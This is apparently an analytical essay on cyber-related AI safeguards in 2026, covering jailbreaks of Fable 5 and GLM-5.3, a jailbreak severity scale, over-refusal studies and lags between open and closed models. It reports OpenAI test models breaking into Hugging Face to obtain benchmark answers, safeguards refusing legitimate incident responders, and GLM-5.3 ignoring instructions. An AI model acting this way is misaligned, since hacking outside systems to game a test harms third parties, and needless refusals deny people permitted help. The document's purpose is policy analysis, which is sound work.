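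The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later said that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that their report had reached the government. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and a member of Project Glasswing, so it had little reason to embarrass the company.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* sets out the best case for the government. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to give the public without safeguards. If people could easily get round the safeguards, the public had the dangerous model after all, and a government would step in if any other technology posed a comparable risk. One might add that officials had to decide quickly about a report they had no agreed way to rate, and that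 they could later reverse a shutdown but not a successful attack on a bank.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that recalled models on this basis would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

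By the end of the month Anthropic had published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also discloses, as the statement of 12 June had not, that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration.

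On these facts the marginal risk was close to zero, and Anthropic had the stronger argument about this particular report. But the fact that weaker models could match what the Amazon researchers obtained doesn't by itself show what a determined attacker could have obtained from a harder target with the same method. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's distinctive hacking abilities. Anthropic was not neutral, but the government did lift the controls after two weeks of joint work on the evidence.

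The directive was also an odd fit for the problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the order did not cover GPT-5.5. Export controls let officials act quickly, but they restrict who receives a technology, which is a poor way to deal with a filter that users can bypass. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If developers do check, some users will have to prove their citizenship before using a model.

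Defenders also lost access, although the Glasswing members using Mythos 5 had already passed Anthropic's checks and the alleged jailbreak concerned safeguards on a different product. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations whose identity it trusted. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later.

The shutdown took effect on a Friday evening, without warning and for reasons unrelated to anything most customers had done. Any organisation that builds its work on a hosted model has to take into account the risk of losing access this way.

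### The repair and its price

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may reveal information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

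The 99% applies to one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against the next one. The 95% that Sharma and colleagues measured is lower but more informative about new techniques, because they tested attacks that the classifier had not seen before.

Still, the speed of the fix is the strongest argument for hosting. Anthropic retrained the filter less than three weeks after a disputed report, and every user got the new filter at once, whereas users of an open model could have kept the old version.

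Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which it lists among the benign uses that Fable 5 should allow. It did not say how much more often. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a newsletter item, cites a drop of about 10 points since June on one benchmark, Apex Sway. The drop was largest on observability tasks, which involve working out what a running system is doing, while results for connecting systems together held up better. A change on one benchmark can have several causes, so this is weak evidence of how much the classifier hinders legitimate users, but it is consistent with what Anthropic admits.

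According to Anthropic's own analysis, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models. To block it, the company made its best public model worse at ordinary programming. That may have been necessary to get the model back, and was probably justified for that reason, but it's difficult to see what attack it prevented.

The biology filter, by contrast, became less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from outside experts, then generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms and lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology,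 toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug research.

Part of that 85% came from allowing more requests, since the launch filter had blocked nearly everything. Anthropic says the classifier also became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. More detailed rules are a plausible reason. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but did not publish a rate. Better rules cannot separate a vaccine researcher from a terrorist when both ask how to grow the same virus. For professional biologists, Anthropic has turned to checking identity, through a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives approved users looser biology safeguards.

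### A scale for jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trick that produces a harmless snippet to one that disables every safeguard. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times worse than the one below.

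Assessors add up a jailbreak's scores for four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find out about it. They can raise the resulting level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, they stop scoring and rate it CJS-0.

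Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious. Today the same behaviour would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale therefore measures marginal risk, and a jailbreak becomes less severe as rival models and tools gain the same abilities.

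If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would also score zero, and a common scale might have prevented the shutdown. However, Anthropic helped write the scale that rates the jailbreak so low, just after the government had switched off its product. Measuring capability gain is sensible, but the result depends on who chooses the comparison models and the test targets.

Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that laboratories listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, so less well-connected researchers presumably fare worse. Anthropic has since opened a bounty programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It has also promised to monitor the main reporting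 channels around the clock and take immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, but it can still be lenient when it grades its own failures.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the standard score for the severity of software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, which correspond closely to three of the four measures in Anthropic's draft. The system is still a proposal, and a government that distrusts developers' filters may also distrust their scores.

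### Release on hold

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The reason given was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has delayed some launches.

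Screening let Anthropic offer the public a model that it would otherwise have kept for selected users. It has gone back to restricting its next models, at least for now, because a filter that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for a more capable one, where the same jailbreak does more damage. The pause is voluntary and Anthropic can end it at any time. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that the company would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it.

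## Hugging Face's breach: safeguards that refused the defenders

Anthropic paused its releases in November because its filters might let too much through. Four months earlier, Hugging Face's security team had the opposite problem when hosted models blocked its requests for help investigating a break-in.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was behind the attack. An automated AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and keys that let one system log in to another). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, which had broken in during testing to find the answers to a hacking benchmark.

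The attacker left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them had failed. The responders therefore had to find the ones that worked. They wanted AI models to read the log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

A model can do this only if it receives large amounts of the actual attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face first sent them to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. The team then ran Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the job in hours,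 when it would usually take days.

The stricter classifier that Anthropic had added to Fable 5 at the start of July may have contributed. Anthropic classes malware analysis as benign in its published boundaries, and reading an attacker's log is much the same work. So the safeguards probably misfired, rather than enforcing a policy against incident response. A classifier can easily make this mistake because the log of a real break-in is full of the commands it is meant to catch.

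### Two benefits of running the model in-house

The absence of refusals was the benefit that got the most attention. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that responders in an active incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get their account flagged. A flagged account may be worse than a refusal, because a suspension could leave the team without the tool during an emergency, rather than without a single answer.

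The other benefit was that no sensitive data left the company. The log referred to stolen credentials, and sending it to a hosted model would have put those credentials on another company's servers. Anthropic was keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days at the time. Hugging Face was already replacing the affected credentials, which limits the damage from a further leak, but a company cannot replace leaked customer records. A team could remove the secrets before sending a log, but it would first have to find them all, which was part of the job.

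Even a hosted model that never wrongly refused a request would have given Hugging Face only the first benefit, because the company would still have had to send it the data.

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. Four days after the disclosure, the company's site carried a practical guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). Preparing in advance also avoids a problem raised by Forrester, which is that Hugging Face's responders had to decide during a live incident whether to trust a model from a foreign supplier. A company would normally take weeks to make that decision.

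Hugging Face has more computing power than most victims, and its staff work with open models every day. A reader commenting under the disclosure asked whether smaller organisations could do the same or were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. If that is right, a mid-sized firm could afford the hardware, but it would still need someone who knows how to use it.

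### What the case proves

Hosted models had safeguards that blocked legitimate emergency work at Hugging Face, and an open model, GLM-5.2, was good enough to replace them. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the team probably lost little quality by switching. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security.

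The breach is much weaker evidence about where attackers get their models. On 16 July Hugging Face guessed that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one, but both guesses were wrong. The models were closed, and OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. Because those safeguards weren't running, the attack can't show whether they stop attackers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) observes that it does show how capable such models have become once the safeguards are removed. Anyone who publishes the weights of an equally capable model has to expect somebody to remove its safeguards.

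The case also complicates the argument for restriction. One of the attacking models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Withholding a model is the strictest restriction available, yet the prototype still harmed another company. Withholding keeps outsiders from misusing a model but doesn't protect them from the developer's own accidents. However, OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards, which it could not have done with downloaded copies.

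David Sacks concluded from the breach that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. He has a point about reading attack logs, because blocking that task on a hosted model stops no attacker if anybody can download a model that does it. But the argument applies only to tasks that the best open model can do. In July the best closed models could still do hacking tasks that no open model could, although Z.ai narrowed the gap weeks later with GLM-5.3. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

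### Would vetting have solved it?

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program and encouraging other defenders to apply. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on its most advanced models in August. Tighter safeguards can block more defenders as well as more attackers, so vetting may matter more than it did in July.

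By the autumn, Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue both covered incident response. If Hugging Face had already had an account of that kind, it would probably have avoided most of the refusals. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, so a team that applied on the day it discovered a similar break-in could spend half the incident waiting, even if Anthropic met its two-day target for decisions. Once approved, the team would still have to send its log outside the company.

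Vetting does suit a small firm better in one respect, because the firm needs no hardware or expertise in running models. A hospital with two IT staff could sensibly enrol in advance and accept the risk to confidentiality, while a bank might prefer to prepare an open model. Hugging Face had not foreseen the problem, but it could still switch models while responding to the breach because it didn't have to apply for access.

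### What happens when honest users explain themselves

When a model misunderstands people, they can also explain why they want the answer. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built a test called CarryOnBench to measure how much this helps. They took 398 requests that sound harmful and gave each one a harmless purpose, based on contexts that human annotators had checked. In one example, a user who asks how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram is taking a marketing course and studying how brands copy influencers.

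For each request, the researchers drew up a checklist of the information the user needs and removed items that could help someone do harm. The checklists average about 18 items, and a model's score is the share it covers. The researchers then simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models, averaging four answers per conversation. The simulated user explained the purpose, pushed back without explaining, or just said something like "I see, okay".

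The models covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist when they received only the suspicious-sounding request, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the same request came with its purpose. They clearly had the information but left it out when the purpose was missing. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Request alone | Purpose stated at once | Purpose explained during a conversation | Conversations with a harmful answer: first answer only → whole conversation |
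|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 5.6% → 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 24.9% → 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the checklist over a conversation than in a single answer with the purpose stated. This comparison slightly favors conversations, because several answers can hold more information than one. But length alone doesn't explain the gains over the first answer. Coverage rose by 24 to 51 points in conversations where the user gave an explanation, and by only 5 to 20 points where the user gave none.

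Users who gave a reason got more complete answers than users who complained. When users explained their purpose, the answer covered about 16 points more of the checklist than that model's average answer, while answers to complaints covered 7 points less. Answers to "I see, okay" covered the least, at 16 points below average. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that models become more suspicious of users who disengage, but it seems more likely that these answers covered less because "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything.

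### The trap in a good excuse

The last column of the table shows that all 14 models were more likely to give at least one harmful answer once users explained themselves. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the share of conversations with a harmful answer rose from 9.4% to 65.0%. Part of the increase is an artefact, because the researchers scored each conversation by its worst answer and a longer conversation has more chances to produce a harmful one. But for every model, the worst answers were more harmful on average when users explained themselves than in equally long conversations without explanations, so the explanations also contributed to the increase.

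All the simulated users were honest. A dishonest user can copy their sentences word for word, and a model that has only the text to go on will give both users the same answer. How far a stated purpose should change a judge's mind follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{statement})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{statement})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

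The last fraction compares how often people with harmful and harmless aims make the statement. Suppose that half of real incident responders mention their job and only one attacker in twenty pretends to have it. The fraction is then 0.05/0.5, or a tenth, and the statement is good evidence of innocence. If all attackers learn that the statement works and start using it, the fraction rises to 1/0.5, or 2, and the statement becomes evidence of harmful aims. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested already behaved a little like this, refusing security students more often when the students said they had authorization.

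Refusing first and relenting after an explanation doesn't solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as those in which the model helped from the start. Such a refusal delays and frustrates honest users, yet an attacker can get past it with one sentence.

A stated purpose can still be useful if the model uses it to decide what to provide, rather than as proof that the user can be trusted. The marketing student needs to know what makes a celebrity's posts recognisable and how parody accounts label themselves, which is of little use to a fraudster. If the model provides only this, it does little harm even if the student was lying. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to this pattern. Explanations raised its coverage by about 30 points, but raised the share of conversations with a harmful answer by only 4 points.

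The same approach would have helped Hugging Face. Its responders needed to know what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched. They already had the attack code, and explaining a log to someone who has it reveals less than writing a new attack. It still reveals something, since an attacker could submit a failed attempt and ask why it failed. A safeguard could allow the timeline and the list of credentials but block advice on making the attack work. Knowing the purpose doesn't help when the useful part of an answer is also the dangerous part, as with attack code for an authorized test, and then only outside evidence about the user helps.

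### When the rule itself is unjust

Zheng and colleagues' requests were harmless once the purpose was clear. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested harder requests, in which the user wants to break a rule that may not deserve to be obeyed. Its examples include a journalist under authoritarian censorship, a tenant whose housing policy discriminates against families, and a worker whose employer changed a rule retroactively.

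They generated 1,290 such cases with a language model. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. Some cases were controls, in which the rule was fair and a model should decline. Each of the others included one of four reasons for disobeying: the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was bad in itself, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good case for an exception. Automated checks removed any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule.

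Across 18 model configurations, the models failed to help in 75.4% of the cases with a bad rule. Dangerous knowledge explains only part of this, because they still failed to help in 59.6% of the cases where helping required none. An automated grader found that in more than half of their refusals, the models discussed whether the rule was legitimate and then declined anyway, but human reviewers thought the grader gave them too much credit for such discussion.

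Being more willing to help did not make a model better at telling bad rules from fair ones. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the bad-rule cases, more than any other model, but it also helped people evade fair rules in 33.5% of the control cases. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the bad-rule cases. Claude and Gemini models were best at making the distinction, though none came close to helping with most bad rules and few fair ones.

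The 75.4% includes every answer that didn't supply a workaround, even a detailed and sympathetic one that sent the user to a lawyer or a complaints office. For a tenant facing illegal discrimination, that referral may be better advice than a way around the policy. Pattison and colleagues deliberately wrote the requests so that legal advice would not count as an answer.

The same problem arises here. In the test, the landlord really is discriminating, because the researchers wrote the story that way. A model in real use has only the tenant's account, and people who break fair rules also tend to think the rules unfair. A sensible judge would therefore weigh what happens if the story is false. A model can believe a user who complains about a housing association's ban on vegetable gardens, since a lie would do the neighbours very little harm, but a false story about an unjust court order could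 put someone in danger.

### Who decides what people may ask

These results support the objection that a few companies decide which questions a very large number of people can get answered. That objection would stand even if the safeguards made fewer mistakes. The companies write the policies, train the judges and handle the complaints. When a model refuses a request, the user can rephrase it, report an error or apply for special access, but the company that blocked the request also decides whether the refusal was right. There is usually no independent body to appeal to. Delangue made a practical version of this point when he said that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

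The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". It was written mainly with governments in mind, and a company can argue that a refusal is nothing like censorship. A bookshop may choose its stock, and nobody has a right to make a particular company's product write a particular text. That argument is good when people have many companies to choose from, but it is less convincing when a handful offer the best models and follow similar policies, because a question one of them blocks may be blocked by the others too.

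Governments sometimes influence these decisions too. Forlini reports that the Trump administration initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its hacking safeguards. A company under such pressure has good reason to refuse too many requests, since officials may punish it for a jailbreak but are unlikely to punish it for turning away a student. The public would also find it harder to challenge a classifier threshold that a company had raised to keep officials happy than a government order to remove a book from a library.

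Supporters of the safeguards reply that people can often find a refused answer elsewhere. When they can, the refusal does little to harm honest users or stop dishonest ones. So the reply supports the claim that a block is both harmless and effective only if attackers are less able than honest users to look elsewhere, which is sometimes the case. For example, an amateur who can't tell good chemistry from bad gains more from a reliable guide than a chemistry student with a teacher does.

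In science, the reply works well for settled knowledge but badly for research. A student whose question about viruses is blocked can open a textbook and lose perhaps an hour. A biologist who wants help interpreting an unpublished experiment can't look up the answer, and Fable 5 still sent professional questions about virology and toxicology to a weaker model after Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August. A strong model might also help a weapons programme most with those questions. Refusing them hinders research but may also prevent harm, which is why vetting makes more sense for a virology laboratory than for a school.

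In security, too, anyone can look up a published flaw and its patch, but nobody could look up what happened inside Hugging Face's systems between 9 and 13 July, because the only record was the log. The company found its answer elsewhere only because it could download another capable model. Some defend strict filters on the grounds that users can go elsewhere. Restricting open weights would weaken that defence, because open models are a large part of the alternative.

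Health information is easy to find but also easy to misread. Public health services explain most symptoms and drugs for free, and users whose questions Fable 5 blocked at launch usually got an answer from a weaker model, so most of them lost little. The loss was larger for someone trying to understand several abnormal lab results at once, with no appointment for three weeks, because general web pages don't combine results for one particular patient. Blocking these users also had little benefit, since answering a question about a cholesterol test doesn't help anyone make a weapon, so Anthropic was right to change that filter.

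People who are refused may also have fewer other places to look. Pattison and colleagues point out that much practical advice about bad landlords, employers and officials has built up in public forums, where one person's question helps many later readers. If people put those questions to models in private, the forums stop growing, and a refusal leaves nothing for anyone else to find. They raise this as a concern and have not measured it. If they are right, refusals may harm users more in ten years than they do now, even if the safeguards never become stricter.

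## GLM-5.3: a model with strong hacking ability released openly

GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face's responders fell back on, had a successor within two months. On 14 August 2026 its Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was so capable at hacking that it needed a slower release. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes the company as saying that the new abilities would help defenders find weaknesses earlier but also created "clear dual-use risks".

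Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more of the training in which a model attempts tasks in simulated workspaces and is rewarded when it succeeds. Some of the tasks involved finding security flaws, so part of the gain in hacking ability was deliberate. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had not intended to double the model's ability to write attacks. A company that trains a model mainly to program better may also make it better at hacking.

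This also limits what anyone can learn by testing an open model before its release. A test measures the model's ability at that time, and further training can increase it. GLM-5.2's weights were already public when Z.ai improved them this much, and other people can now try the same with GLM-5.3, though few of them have Z.ai's skill or supply of training tasks.

### Eleven days

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 in stages. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model immediately, while selected security partners tested it in controlled settings. API access would follow, and Z.ai would release the weights last, after two weeks. Z.ai screened requests on its own servers with a classifier and monitored the model's written reasoning. Nathan Lambert thought such measures barely mattered if the weights would be released anyway. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how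 people used or modified the model once the weights were out.

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the announcement and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. About three weeks before Brockman's warning, OpenAI had also signed the open letter for open weights. The warning doesn't contradict the letter, which concedes that open weights carry real risks, but it shows that supporting open weights in general does little to settle whether a particular model should be released.

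The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3*, noze's technical note on the release. The licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, apart from one clause that applies above $10 billion. The early release cut the head start that Anthropic's selected defenders had with Mythos Preview from 143 days to 140.

Eleven days is long enough for partners to try a model and report obvious problems, but too short to repair much software, given that the usual disclosure period is 90 days. The delay was still better than none, mainly because it gave people notice.

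### How good it is at hacking

Z.ai published its own comparison with Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model available only to vetted users. Baptista and Chen reported these figures:

| Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-writing tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
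| Attack-writing tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 are equally good at finding flaws, but their ability to exploit them differs widely. Extra time also helped Mythos 5 more. According to noze, Z.ai adjusted the hours for how fast each model produces text, so they are not clock time.

In CyberGym, a model reads source code and has to trigger an error that proves a known flaw exists. Finding unknown flaws is harder, and most of the work comes after a model triggers a crash. An earlier noze note, *GLM-5.3* (2026), points out that the CyberGym researchers checked 759 crashes from their models by hand and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

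Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench starts later in the process. The model receives one of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and tries to exploit it in stages. It has to reach the faulty code and make it crash, then read and write memory it should not be able to touch, then take control of what the program does next. At the final stage, it can run any code it likes on the victim's machine. A model can score well by getting partway many times, so the average is a poor measure of how often it reaches the final stage.

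Z.ai had an obvious interest in good scores, but its numbers match outside tests where those exist. On ExploitBench, it reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3. British and American government testers got 24% and 32% in July, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

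Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September. In 410 attempts at attacking a browser, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit 50 times (12%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (14%). Blanco (2026) repeats these figures in *GLM-5.3*, an article for an Argentine hosting company. The difference between the two models is small enough to be chance. If every attempt had the same 12% chance, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 73% of the time. But the successes probably cluster on the easier flaws, so repetition helps less than that.

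GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with the model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in April, but Z.ai's own table shows that it still trailed the best models of August.

Anthropic sells a competing product and had predicted that open models would soon reach this level, so it gained from a frightening result. But others came to similar conclusions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. In October, the security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models. In separate tests, the model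 repeatedly ignored instructions, which should worry a defender who wants to let it operate freely on a company network.

### Safeguards that come with the weights

Anthropic also tested how easily an attacker could get GLM-5.3 to help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

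Part of this difference comes from hosting, since a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has no classifiers around it. If Z.ai had trained the model to refuse more, an amateur might have given up, but a skilled attacker would not have. CAISI (2026) made the same point about GLM-5.2 in July.

GLM-5.3 was also not unusual among open models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help write attacks, and the joint British and American tests found the same of Kimi K3. Fasano and colleagues' claim that GLM-5.3 differs from "other frontier models" in lacking meaningful safeguards holds for closed models, but not for the strongest open models, which had lacked them all summer.

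### How far behind are open models?

The time an open model takes to catch up tells defenders roughly how long they have to prepare. Researchers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. If *S* is a model's score and *t* its release date, and *c* stands for any closed model, then

$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{open}} - \min\{\,t_c : S_c \ge S_{\text{open}}\,\}$$

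AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, did this in July with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work for someone with over ten years' experience. The second was a group of simulated company networks. Taking over the one AISI describes in detail requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

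CAISI combines results from many tests into one ability score, in a way that resembles how examiners compare students who sat different papers. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. With *θ* for the model's ability and *d* for the task's difficulty, a scale of this kind gives the probability *p* of success as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(\theta - d)/400}$$

A model that solves a task half the time has odds of one to one. A model that is 400 points better has odds of ten to one and solves the same task about 91% of the time. A lag is the time between two models reaching the same *θ*.

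| Test | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
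| CAISI, all abilities | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the results from the short tasks more than those from the networks, because it has fewer networks and can't always tell whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no defenders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

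*Open-weight models*, published by the research group Epoch AI, put open models' lag in hacking at six to seven months on 16 October. Epoch AI and AISI use different measures, so this doesn't mean that the gap had widened since July. Epoch AI puts the lag in general ability at an average of four months since January, so by its figures open models are further behind in hacking than in other areas. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite.

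The answer also depends on which date we count from. GLM-5.3's weights came out 140 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but only 77 days after it released Fable 5, its first model of this class that the public could use. A small hospital with no prospect of getting Mythos Preview had at most those 77 days to use such a model before GLM-5.3 came out, and Fable 5's classifiers blocked some of what the hospital might have wanted to do.

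Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can also hide how suddenly a particular ability arrives. In July, Kimi K3 reached the top of the ExploitBench ladder on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. A month later, an open model could reach the top. AISI was right to warn in July that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

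### Six quiet weeks, then October

On 6 October, six weeks after the release, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have accelerated incidents without creating a new kind of danger. He was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminal hands.

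Six quiet weeks are good evidence against a prediction of immediate chaos, because people would notice if hospitals and banks stopped working, even without knowing which model the attacker used. They are very weak evidence against the smaller claim that criminals were already using GLM-5.3 to do serious damage somewhere. Suppose someone thought this claim had a 50% chance of being true, and that if it was true, there was a 10% chance of anybody publicly tracing an attack to the model within six weeks. If nobody did, their estimate should fall only to about 47%.

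A run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". The worst flaw was in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites. It let attackers take over the computer running any site with an unpatched version. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that several teams had found it while using GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, for defence. The plan was to deploy the patch before announcing the flaw, but the secrecy broke down more than six hours early.

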